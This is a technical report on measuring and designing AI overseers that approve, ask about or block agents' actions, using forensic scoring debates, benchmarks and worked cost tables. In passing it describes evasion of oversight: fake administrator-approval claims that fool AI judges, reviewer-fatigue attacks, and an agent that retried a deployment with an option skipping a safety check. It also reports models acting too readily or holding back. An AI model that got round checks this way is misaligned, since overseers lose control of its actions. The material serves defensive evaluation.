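To tell whether an overseer that now asks more often has improved, a designer has to score its verdicts on cases with known answers. The usual scores are accuracy and false-positive rate, but both are easy to misread once there is a third verdict, because an overseer can avoid errors by deciding fewer cases.

*Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an imaginary forensic method that answers "inconclusive" every time. Its false-positive and false-negative rates are both 0%, just like those of a method that is always right. Similarly, an overseer that escalated every action would never wrongly approve or block one.

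Accuracy, the share of all cases that the overseer gets right, can mislead even with two verdicts because it mostly reflects the most common kind of case. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on several sets of agents' actions. On one set, the classifier Qwen3-Guard had an accuracy of about 71% (implied by the paper's averages) but an F1 score of zero. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are right, so Qwen3-Guard caught essentially no unsafe actions, and its accuracy came from classifying safe actions correctly.

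### A table of true states and verdicts

A better method is to count every combination of true state and verdict. The table shows these counts for the first section's batch of 1,000 actions. Suppose that 950 of the 980 harmless actions should run without a question, and that the overseer's policy requires a question about the other 30, for instance because the user never gave permission.

| True state | Approve | Ask | Block | Total |
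|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should run | 937 | 12 (needless questions) | 1 (false block) | 950 |
| Needs a question | 10 (missed questions) | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Harmful | 3 (false approvals) | 8 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 950 | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |

The overseer approved 15% of the harmful actions and blocked 0.1% of the harmless ones. It failed to ask a question for a third of the actions that needed one. It asked needlessly about only 1.3% of the actions that should run, but those questions were 30% of all the questions it asked, so the choice of denominator matters as much here as it does for undertriage.

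If the right verdict for a harmful action is "block", the overseer's accuracy is 96.6%, barely above the 95% that approving everything would score.

Selective prediction's measures of risk and coverage would leave the eight harmful actions in the "ask" column out of the error rate. But an "ask" carries information about harm. The overseer asked about 40% of the harmful actions and 3.3% of the harmless ones, a ratio of about 12. An "ask" multiplies the odds of harm by this ratio, raising the probability from 2% to 20%. If the ratio were close to 1, the overseer would be choosing its questions almost at random.

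A method's two error rates don't show which conclusion an "inconclusive" supports. Swofford and colleagues describe two more imaginary methods, each with both error rates at 1%. One answers "inconclusive" four times as often when the samples don't match as when they do, and the other does the reverse. An "inconclusive" is therefore evidence against a match if it comes from the first method, and evidence for one if it comes from the second. Publishing the full table of counts avoids the problem, because readers can calculate any rate they need.

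More verdicts require more columns in the table, and usually more rows. If an overseer has separate verdicts for a missing fact and a missing permission, the table needs a row for each so that readers can see whether the overseer confuses them. Conditional approvals also need their own column.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even a low false block rate can produce more false blocks than correct ones if harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and that the overseer has the 0.4% false block rate and 17% miss rate of Claude Code's two-stage overseer. It would block about 40 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones, so about one block in six would be correct. Anthropic measured the false block rate on ordinary traffic and the miss rate on a separate sample of 52 overeager actions, so combining them is only an illustration.

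| Harmful actions in 10,000 | False blocks | Harmful actions caught | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |
| 200 | 39 | 166 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 20 | 4,150 | 99.5% |

The last row is typical of a test set in which half the actions are harmful. A developer could truthfully report that 99.5% of the overseer's blocks in such a test were right, even if most of the blocks that users see are mistakes.

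With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, the overseer's accuracy is 99.6%, which is lower than the 99.9% it would get by approving everything. It is still well worth using because, at this report's example losses of 100 for a false approval and 4 for a false block, it reduces the total loss from 1,000 to about 330. The low share of correct blocks matters mainly because of how people respond to it. A user who has seen five mistaken blocks may override the sixth without reading it.

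Testing is also harder when harm is rare. At this rate, a designer would have to label about 200,000 real actions to find 200 harmful ones. It is more practical to measure the miss rate on a separate collection of harmful actions and the false block rate on ordinary traffic, then use both to calculate how the overseer would perform on the real mix of actions.

### How to count "inconclusive"

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to score a third verdict. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They can report an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns) or an inconclusive result. According to *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025), the error rate in the first publication of a study of examiners' accuracy is often the number of wrong answers divided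 by the number of all answers, including inconclusive ones.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports a large study for the FBI in which 173 volunteer examiners made deliberately difficult comparisons. For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications, 961 correct eliminations and 1,861 inconclusive judgements. For bullets from the same gun, they made 41 false eliminations, 1,076 correct identifications and 288 inconclusive judgements. The error rates depend on how one counts the inconclusive judgements.

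| Inconclusive results | Error rate, different guns | Error rate, same gun |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 41 of 1,405 (2.9%) |
| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 41 of 1,117 (3.7%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66.2%) | 329 of 1,405 (23.4%) |

For bullets from different guns, the highest rate is 94 times the lowest, though the examiners' answers are the same in every row.

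#### The dispute

Monson and colleagues argue that an inconclusive result isn't an error because the examiner makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet. Some bullets carry too few marks for a definite answer, and an examiner who says so avoids guessing. In their view, counting these results with false identifications would mix a harmful mistake with a harmless admission of uncertainty. Some inconclusive results also reflect laboratory rules, since 7% of the examiners weren't allowed to eliminate a gun based on its individual marks.

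Critics reply that the error rate is low partly because examiners choose which comparisons to answer definitely. *A call for open science in forensics* argues that scoring only the definite answers is circular, because examiners do well on the comparisons they find easier to judge. An inconclusive result can also be a failure if the marks were clear enough for a definite answer.

*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) makes this case with a 2023 commercial proficiency test. None of the test's four questioned bullets came from the gun under examination. On the three difficult ones, examiners wrongly reported a match 19% of the time and answered "inconclusive" 48% of the time. The testing company accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. If the inconclusive answers were excluded, the error rate would be about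 37%. The examiners' professional association, which had never treated an inconclusive result as an error, now says laboratories should check whether each one was appropriate.

Penalizing every "ask" as an error carries the opposite danger, since it could push an overseer's developers towards a model that guesses. Something similar happened in the test when an examiner, who wrongly believed that the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive results, reported the nearest definite conclusion instead.

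#### A way to score the third verdict

Swofford and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking separately how well a method distinguishes matching samples from non-matching ones and whether the examiner followed the method. An inconclusive result is neither correct nor incorrect about the gun, but it is inappropriate if the method's criteria called for a definite answer.

The same separation works for an overseer. In the branch deletion example, if the policy requires the overseer to ask about ambiguous targets, asking is appropriate and approving is not, even if the user did want the server's branches deleted. A designer should therefore record both whether the action was harmful and which verdict the policy required.

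Measuring what the third verdict predicts also helps. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023) found that examiners answered "inconclusive" on 36% of comparisons from different guns but only 6.5% from the same gun. An inconclusive result therefore multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 5.6, and Guyll and colleagues urge prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence. Examiners correctly eliminated 99.1% of the different-gun comparisons on which they gave a definite answer, but only 63.5% of all different-gun comparisons, so leaving out the inconclusive results would also have hidden a weakness.

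Unlike forensic scientists, an overseer's designer can also score the final result in a test, because after an "ask" someone or something decides whether the action runs.

### DelegationBench

Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, an October 2026 benchmark, tests whether agreement with human labels is a good measure of when an AI system should ask. It contains 156 short scenarios, each with a user's instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model chooses one of four responses:

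- act
- ask for permission
- request a missing fact
- refuse for another reason, such as harm

Ten models judged every scenario five times, for a total of 7,800 judgements. Three computer science students had labelled the scenarios independently.

The benchmark's most useful feature is its 48 matched pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair differ in one respect. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up generated files. In one case the agent proposes moving a file to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, and in the other it proposes deleting the file permanently. There are 12 pairs for each of four differences: whether the user requested the action, how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether other people would see it.

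#### A keyword rule that beat eight models

Pochampally wrote a keyword rule that outputs "request a fact" if the text contains one of 15 phrases about missing information, "ask permission" if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and "act" otherwise. Its output matched the students' answers on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its output changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' rates of acting moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34 pairs.

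The rule's score shows that a method can reach high agreement while ignoring most of the relevant differences. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the highest agreement of any model, yet its rate of acting didn't change in any of the 12 pairs about how serious a mistake would be. Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the benchmark, so the rule's score doesn't show that a keyword list would work elsewhere.

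| Model | Agreement on all four responses | Acted when the students wouldn't | Didn't act when the students would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

Across all ten models, the rate of acting too readily ranged from about 20% to 59%, while the rate of holding back too often stayed between 19% and 29%. A designer who chose a model by agreement alone would not see how widely the models differ in acting too readily.

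Whether the user had requested the action mattered most. When the user hadn't, the models acted 78 to 100 percentage points less often. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, and whether other people would see the result made little difference. However, 13 of the 24 pairs about costs and reversibility also changed something else, so these estimates are rough.

#### Modest agreement between the students

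The students often disagreed. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose. When two students chose the same label, the third agreed only 74–80% of the time, depending on the student, so a model score much above that range wouldn't be meaningful.

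The majority labels include 69 "act" and 71 "ask", but only eight "request" and one "refuse", so the benchmark can't be used to rank models on the last two. The students and the models also differed on unrequested actions, since most students still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 such scenarios. The models may have been too cautious or the students too relaxed, but nobody can call either answer wrong without a written policy that settles the question.

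Models had far less trouble when the rules were explicit. Three models reached a balanced accuracy of 97–100% on simple cases with a written policy. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it should ask. Much of the disagreement on the main benchmark may therefore come more from unclear standards than from an inability to apply clear ones.

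#### Question format

Pochampally gave each model 48 of the scenarios in five equivalent formats, such as a menu, a shorter menu and an open question. Across formats, the share of scenarios in which the model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Varying the order of the options brought nearly every model's answers closer to the students' votes. Pochampally cites earlier studies in which order changed models' answers, but the two experiments on order in the previous section found only small effects. A test should therefore vary the order, use several formats and report how much the results differ.

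#### Judging and acting

In another test, the models carried out the same 48 scenarios as tasks with simulated tools, and could ask the user a question at any time. All ten asked less often than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. The cause of the drop is unknown because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, in the tasks the model had to devise the action itself, and nothing mentioned permission.

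The drop is a warning for designs that rely on the agent to ask, such as Claude Code's auto mode. It doesn't necessarily mean that overseers ask too rarely, because an overseer's job resembles the judging test.

Pochampally also tested what the agent did when its question was answered with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent went ahead in 97.5% of cases when it had simply asked for permission. That fell to 75% when the question also requested information, 65% when it offered an alternative, and 33% when it was about timing. An approval button is evidently not enough when the agent asks a question that "yes" doesn't answer, such as "Now or after the meeting?"

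### Error rates on a different kind of violation

An error rate measured on one kind of harmful action may greatly understate the error rate on another. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested the classifier Llama Guard 3 on two collections.

| | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that Ray selected, including privacy, payment and destructive violations | 15% | 9% |
| Attackers' goals and users' requests from the benchmark AgentDojo | 46% | 10% |

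The miss rate tripled, but the false block rate hardly changed. A designer who monitored only false blocks after moving the classifier to a new application would not have noticed the increase in misses. The 46% comes from 35 attackers' goals, so its 95% interval is roughly 30% to 62%. The classifier also saw only the text of each goal or request, without the context that an overseer would normally have.

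Ray attributes the difference to the classifier's training, which taught it to recognize harmful content, not violations of an agent's policy. An instruction to send money to a new account can look ordinary and be harmful only because it came from an attacker. Consistent with this explanation, Zheng and colleagues reported that the same classifier had an F1 score of 82.3 on actions from a benchmark of openly harmful tasks and 26.1 on actions from AgentDojo.

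An attacker can also change the error rate deliberately. Ray took the attackers' goals shown to 11 AI judges and added a short claim that an administrator had already given approval. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the judges, including Gemma 2 9B, whose rate rose from 23% to 80%. The miss rates of two Claude 4.5 models fell slightly, which could be due to chance. Newer models may resist this trick, but a test without such tricks measures only how the overseer performs when nobody is trying to fool it.

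### Testing the overseer together with the agent

Scoring each action separately also leaves out what the agent does after a block. Ray gives a theoretical example of two systems whose overseers have identical error rates and whose agents behave identically when nothing stops them. After a block, one agent ends the task, while the other proposes a new violation. No amount of data from runs without an overseer could distinguish the two systems.

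Ray then ran a small agent 949 times under each of three conditions while attackers tried to hijack it. The two overseers were small models with different thresholds.

| | No overseer | Lenient overseer | Strict overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 30 | 4 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The strict overseer prevented most attacks but also a lot of work. In one group of 560 office tasks, no attack succeeded even without an overseer, yet the strict overseer blocked 85% of the calls, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient overseer's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

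A second experiment paired 389 runs with and without each overseer. With the strict one, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and 5 only when it was present. With the lenient one, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that a block can lead an agent to take different steps, during which another attack works. Some of the attacks that succeeded only with an overseer present may be due to variation between runs, but counting only the attacks an overseer prevented would miss them all.

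#### A test plan

These results suggest testing the overseer alone first and then testing the whole system.

1. Write down the policy, what the overseer can see, who answers questions, how often the agent may retry and what happens if no answer arrives. Changing any of these may change the results.
2. Collect a random sample of real actions to measure false blocks and needless questions, and a separate set of harmful actions to measure false approvals. Report each kind of harm separately. If the overseer misses none of 300 independent harmful actions, the true miss rate for such actions is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence).
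3. Add matched pairs that change one important fact, such as whether a backup exists or whether the user gave permission.
4. Have at least two people label each case independently, once for harm and once for the verdict the policy requires. Report how often they agree.
5. Run the overseer on these cases and fill in the table of true states and verdicts. Repeat this with different formats and with text that tries to mislead the overseer.
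6. Run complete tasks with the agent, the overseer and human reviewers. Use the same tasks with and without the new verdict, and count the tasks whose results change in each direction. Include harmful actions that can't do real damage, unanswered questions and outages.
7. Check what the agent actually changed, whether it finished the task and how much of people's time it took.
8. Recalculate the totals for the share of harmful actions expected in real use.

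Step 7 needs some human checking. In DelegationBench, software that required an exact match accepted only 600 of 1,011 tool calls as the intended action, but two reviewers who examined a sample estimated that about 95% of the calls were right. Most of the mismatches were differences in formatting.

The reviewers in step 6 should be similar to the people who will do the job, and they should review a realistic mix of cases. A simulated reviewer with a fixed catch rate is useful for finding software faults, but it can't show whether real reviewers get tired or misunderstand the questions.

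The next table shows the final outcomes of the 20 harmful actions in the batch of 1,000, using invented results for the reviewer and the agent.

| What happened | Harmful actions | Harm done |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer approved the action | 3 | 3 |
| The overseer blocked it, and the agent gave up or found a safe route | 8 | 0 |
| The overseer blocked it, and the agent got the same result another way | 1 | 1 |
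| The overseer asked, and the reviewer refused | 4 | 0 |
| The overseer asked, and the reviewer approved | 2 | 2 |
| The overseer asked, and nobody answered | 2 | 2 if the default is "proceed", 0 if it is "stop" |

The overseer approves 15% of the harmful actions, but the whole system lets 30% do harm if unanswered questions default to "stop" and 40% if they default to "proceed". If a quarter of the 32 questions about harmless actions also go unanswered, defaulting to "stop" rather than "proceed" prevents two harmful actions but holds up eight harmless ones.

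## A complete design worked through with numbers

Suppose a company's coding agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, and a designer has to choose the verdicts for its overseer. The agent and its numbers are invented. The designer can work in this order:

1. List the states a case can be in.
2. List the next steps that really exist.
3. Price each kind of error, and each question.
4. Remove every verdict that is never the cheapest.
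5. Set thresholds between the verdicts that remain.
6. Fit the number of questions to the reviewers' time.
7. Choose what happens when nobody answers.
8. Test the whole system, then watch it in use.

### States, next steps and prices

In this example an action is either harmless or harmful. A fuller design would add a third state for actions that lack permission. The overseer sorts actions into four bands by their probability of harm. Its probabilities are calibrated, so 2% of the actions in the 2% band are harmful.

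The overseer's verdicts are approve, block and ask, because the software can only run an action, stop it, or hold it while an engineer answers a question. Conditional approval and requests for information would have no effect, since the software can't make backups or look up missing facts. "Abstain" would only trigger one of the three existing outcomes.

An "ask" verdict also needs a fully defined escalation route. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the route must specify who decides, what evidence they get, which verdicts they can give, what stays paused and what restarts it.

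As in the earlier examples, the penalty is 100 for a false approval, 4 for a false block and 1 for a question. The engineer catches 90% of harmful actions and approves every harmless one. The last three columns show the penalty for giving every action in a band the same verdict.

| Band | Actions | Harmful | Harmless | Approve all | Block all | Ask about all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 | 8,991 | 900 | 35,964 | 9,090 |
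| 2% | 800 | 16 | 784 | 1,600 | 3,136 | 960 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 | 3,000 | 480 | 450 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 10 | 4,000 | 40 | 450 |

In the 2% band, approving all 800 actions lets through 16 harmful ones, for a loss of 16 × 100 = 1,600. Blocking them all stops 784 harmless ones, for a loss of 784 × 4 = 3,136. Asking the engineer about them all gives a loss of 960, made up of 800 for the questions and 160 for the 1.6 harmful actions that the engineer misses.

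### Adding "ask"

With only two verdicts, the overseer should block any action with more than a 3.85% chance of being harmful. It approves the 0.1% and 2% bands and blocks the other two, for a total loss of 900 + 1,600 + 480 + 40 = 3,020. It lets through 9 + 16 = 25 harmful actions and blocks 130 harmless ones.

With the third verdict, asking has the lowest cost when the probability of harm is between 1/90 (1.1%) and 3/14 (21%). The overseer now asks about the 2% and 20% bands, and the total cost falls to 900 + 960 + 450 + 40 = 2,350. In total, 13.6 harmful actions get through: 9 in the lowest band, 1.6 in the 2% band and 3 in the 20% band. False blocks fall to 10.

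The reviewer's catch rate determines whether this works. Suppose the same 950 questions go to a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did.

| Band | Verdict | Calculation | Cost | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | approve | 9 × 100 | 900 | 9 |
| 2% | ask | 800 + 16 × 0.864 × 100 | 2,182 | 13.8 |
| 20% | ask | 150 + 30 × 0.864 × 100 | 2,742 | 25.9 |
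| 80% | block | 10 × 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | | 5,864 | 48.7 |

This is almost twice the cost without a reviewer. Most of the increase comes from the 20% band, where the two-verdict overseer blocks all 30 harmful actions and this reviewer approves about 26. In the 2% band, the reviewer stops about two harmful actions that would otherwise run, but answers 800 questions to do it.

The designer can calculate beforehand how good the reviewer has to be. If h is the catch rate, the design with 950 questions costs

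900 + 40 + 950 + 4,600 × (1 − h)

because the two bands contain 46 harmful actions. This is below 3,020 only if h is above 75%. The number of harmful actions let through, 9 + 46 × (1 − h), is below 25 if h is above 65%. With a catch rate of 70%, then, the questions would prevent some harm but not enough to justify the interruptions.

Asking about the 2% band is worthwhile if h is above 50%, but asking about the 20% band is worthwhile only if h is above 89%. Compared with blocking, asking those 150 questions lowers the total by only 30 when h is 90% and raises it by 270 when h is 80%. A cautious designer would therefore block the 20% band even with the better reviewer. Blocking it raises the total from 2,350 to 2,380 and lowers the number of harmful actions let through from 13.6 to 10.6, but it also blocks 120 more harmless actions.

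### Choosing which questions to ask

At two minutes each, 950 questions take almost 32 hours. Suppose the company has one engineer with five hours a day, enough for 150 questions. Sending the engineer the most suspicious actions is the worst of the three choices below in this example, though it is an obvious rule.

| 150 questions about | Change from the two-verdict design | Total cost | Harmful actions let through |
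|---|---|---|---|
| The 2% band | saves 150 × 0.8 = 120 | 2,900 | 22.3 |
| The 20% band | saves 150 × 0.2 = 30 | 2,990 | 28 |
| The most suspicious actions (50 at 80%, 100 at 20%) | adds 50 × 8.2, saves 100 × 0.2 | 3,410 | 31 |

For an action in the 2% band, approving has an expected loss of 2 and asking the engineer has an expected loss of 1.2, so asking reduces the loss by 0.8. In the 20% band, asking reduces the expected loss by 0.2, from 3.2 for blocking to 3. In the 80% band, asking raises it from 0.8 for blocking to 9, because the engineer may approve an action that the overseer would have stopped.

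*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) applies the value of information to human reviewers and proves that consulting one is worth exactly the expected gain from the cases where the reviewer's answer changes the best action. In the 80% band, the engineer's approval would lower the probability of harm only to 0.08/0.28, or 29%, at which the overseer should still block.

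Shah and colleagues also tested the rule on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read. When an AI model could consult a radiologist on 20% of cases, choosing those cases by expected gain raised the share of right answers by 16.4 percentage points, compared with 14.4 points for choosing the cases closest to the model's decision threshold and 7.6 points for choosing at random. But when correctly ruling out a condition counted five times as much as correctly finding one, no method of choosing cases helped much, because a radiologist's opinion rarely changed the best action.

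Which band to review first depends on the reviewer's catch rate, h. Reviewing a question saves 2h − 1 in the 2% band and 20h − 17.8 in the 20% band, so the 20% band saves more only when h is above 93.3%. A perfect reviewer should start with the 20% band, where each review saves 2.2 instead of 1.

A second opinion is one way to get closer to that. Suppose another engineer, who is equally good and whose mistakes are independent of the first's, checks the 123 actions in the 20% band that the first approves. The total for the band is then 150 + 123 + 30 = 303, compared with 450 for one reviewer and 480 for blocking. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) found a similar benefit in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, which studied photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of cases and an algorithm on 4%. When the algorithm handled some cases alone and the time saved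 went to getting more doctors' opinions on the rest, errors fell to about 3.5%.

#### Questions that take longer or that nobody can answer

If questions take different amounts of time, the designer should rank them by saving per minute. Suppose a question about the 2% band takes five minutes and one about the 20% band takes one. The first saves 0.16 per minute and the second saves 0.20, so the question about the 20% band goes first.

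Some actions are also easier for a person to judge than others. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each case by multiplying its risk by how fixable and how severe the error is, then dividing by the effort of reviewing it. They tested this on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking by risk alone found nearly as many wrong answers as the full score, but only about 43 of them were fixable, compared with 102 for the full score. No people took part, and Park and colleagues set the fixability of each type of error themselves, so the test shows how the method works more than how much it would help real reviewers. For the coding agent, it suggests choosing the 150 questions from the 2% band that an engineer can answer, such as which branches a user meant.

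With several reviewers, the system must also choose who reviews each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that assigns a whole batch of cases at once while keeping each reviewer within a workload limit. The limits can change daily without retraining. In simulated fraud reviews with nine artificial analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

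### When the reviewer's accuracy changes during the day

A fixed catch rate is a simplification. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the engineer wrongly refused harmless actions at the same rates, each question about the 2% band would lose 3.92 × 17.3% = 0.68 in the early morning and 3.92 × 28.3% = 1.11 in the late morning. The question saves 0.8 before this loss, so it would be worth asking in the early morning but not in the late morning. The engineer's error rates may differ from the radiologists', but the example shows that a modest change in accuracy can reverse the decision.

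Mou and colleagues train a system that adjusts how often it defers according to the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead models accuracy as rising while a person warms up and then falling as cases accumulate. Its system sets both a minimum and a maximum share of cases for the person. Both studies used simulated experts. A simple version for the coding agent would stop asking the engineer about the 2% band whenever their recent catch rate on planted harmful actions drops below 50%.

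An attacker could deliberately tire the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the overseer escalated 88% of routine actions, and never when it escalated 26%. With around 100 harmless actions, the attack started to succeed at the 26% rate too. The simulation relies on assumptions about how people tire, so only the direction of the result is informative.

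If there are still too many questions, the designer can reduce the number of actions that need review. OpenAI advises Codex users to adjust the sandbox to cover common safe work, instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same routine requests.

### Choosing the default

Suppose the company hires enough engineers to answer all 950 questions, but a tenth get no answer. Each unanswered question still costs 1, and then the default applies.

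| Default | Extra cost, 2% band (80 cases) | Extra cost, 20% band (15 cases) | Total cost | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 144 | 270 | 2,764 | 17.7 |
| Always stop | 298 | 18 | 2,666 | 13.1 |
| Proceed at 2%, stop at 20% | 144 | 18 | 2,512 | 14.7 |

The default with the lowest loss in each band is whatever the overseer would have done without a reviewer. But a default of "proceed" gives an attacker a reason to jam the queue, which the calculation doesn't include. Always defaulting to "stop" adds only about 154 to the loss, which seems a reasonable trade for removing that incentive.

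### Testing the design

The previous section's test plan applies here, with two additions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sending a real rejection through the whole route to confirm that it stops the action. The book's author had built an approval queue for an agent, and an audit found scripts that let actions run when a required component was missing.

The other addition is to measure the engineer's catch rate under normal working conditions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest planting known bad outputs among the real requests. They also suggest giving people plenty of time to work out the right answers to past cases, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch at their usual workload. If the engineer catches 90 of 100 planted actions, the measured rate of 90%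 has a margin of error of about six points. That is precise enough to justify questions about the 2% band, which need a catch rate of 50%, but not about the 20% band, which need 89%.

### If the agent can recover from a denial

Suppose the overseer explains its denials and the agent usually finds a safer route, so the loss from a false block is 0.5 instead of 4. The threshold for blocking then falls to 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%, so the overseer also blocks the 2% band.

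| Band | Verdict | Calculation | Cost | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | approve | 9 × 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 2% | block | 784 × 0.5 | 392 | 784 |
| 20% | block | 120 × 0.5 | 60 | 120 |
| 80% | block | 10 × 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | | | 1,357 | 914 |

Only 9 harmful actions get through, and the cost is 1,663 lower than in the original two-verdict design. By comparison, the engineer's 150 questions reduced the cost by 120.

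Asking is no longer worthwhile because a question adds a loss of 1, twice the loss from the false block it might prevent. Even a perfect reviewer wouldn't change this, since the earlier formula now gives a minimum catch rate of 1/100 + 1/0.5, or 201%. With a 90% catch rate, asking about the 2% band becomes worthwhile again if the loss from a false block exceeds 1.22, and asking about the 20% band if it exceeds 3.75.

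#### How the gain could disappear

The cost of 0.5 for a false block assumes that agents nearly always recover. If a retry costs 0.1 and a stalled task costs 4, the agent has to recover from 90% of false blocks to keep the average cost at 0.5 (0.1 + 4 × 10%). Trębacz and colleagues report recovery after more than half of Codex's denials. If agents recover from exactly half of false blocks, each one costs 2.1 on average. Approving the 2% band then costs 1,600 and blocking it costs 1,646, so blocking would stop 16 more harmful actions for an extra 46. Asking the 90% reviewer costs 960, less than either option, so questions are useful again.

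The overseer would also deny 1,000 actions a day, of which only 86 are harmful. A long session would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 denials after about 200 actions on average. If all 10,000 actions belonged to such sessions and the count restarted after each pause, there would be 50 pauses. If a user with the 13.6% catch rate were asked about a typical blocked action at each pause, about 4.3 of the 50 actions would be harmful, and the user would approve 3.7 of them. Adding 50 for the questions and 372 for the harm, and subtracting 23 for the false blocks avoided, gives a total of about 1,756.

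That is still far below 3,020. The greater danger is that users get tired of mistaken denials and switch the overseer off. Without an overseer, all 95 harmful actions would run, at a cost of 9,500. If x is the share of actions that run without the overseer, the average cost is 9,500x + 1,357(1 − x), which reaches 3,020 when x is about 20%.

Retries can do as much damage. Anthropic describes an agent that, after its deployment command failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skipped the check. If agents got the same harmful result another way after 17 of the 86 correct blocks, or about one in five, they would erase the whole gain. A stricter limit on denials would stop more of these attempts, but with 914 false blocks it would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

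### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table again assumes a loss of 4 for a false block and a reviewer with time for every question. Each row changes one assumption and shows the verdicts that then give the lowest loss. In every row, the overseer approves the 0.1% band and blocks the 80% band.

| Changed assumption | 2% band | 20% band | Total cost | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
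| None | ask | ask | 900 + 960 + 450 + 40 = 2,350 | 13.6 |
| Reviewer catches 80% | ask | block | 900 + 1,120 + 480 + 40 = 2,540 | 12.2 |
| A question costs 2 | approve | block | 900 + 1,600 + 480 + 40 = 3,020 | 25 |
| A false block costs 8 | ask | ask | 900 + 960 + 450 + 80 = 2,390 | 13.6 |
| A false approval costs 1,000 | ask | block | 9,000 + 2,400 + 480 + 40 = 11,920 | 10.6 |
| The 0.1% band is really 0.3% harmful | ask | ask | 2,700 + 960 + 450 + 40 = 4,150 | 31.6 |
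| A backup costs 0.5 and cuts harm from 100 to 10 | approve with backup | approve with backup | 900 + 560 + 375 + 40 = 1,875 | 9, plus 46 with backups |

Doubling the penalty for a question eliminates the third verdict, "ask", so a slow or confusing prompt can make that verdict worthless. The results hardly change if the penalty for a false block doubles, because this design makes only ten false blocks.

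The row for the 0.1% band is the most worrying. Underestimating the band's rate of harmful actions by 0.2 percentage points adds 1,800 to the total, more than any reviewer in this example could remove. The overseer would still approve the band at the true rate, so better thresholds wouldn't help. A random audit of approved actions would reveal the error, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audited actions, none of them harmful.

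A single weight of 100 also doesn't reflect the large differences between actions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and a designer could put such changes in a separate table with their own weights.

### Warning signs in operation

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per request, escalations, overrides and the catch rate on planted errors. Trębacz and colleagues also monitor added delay and the commands that Auto-review flags most often. The checklist combines these measures with limits from the example, and a designer would have to recalculate those limits for another system.

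| Warning sign | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch under 50% of planted harmful actions | Questions about the 2% band cost more than they save | Stop asking, and use the cheaper of "approve" and "block" |
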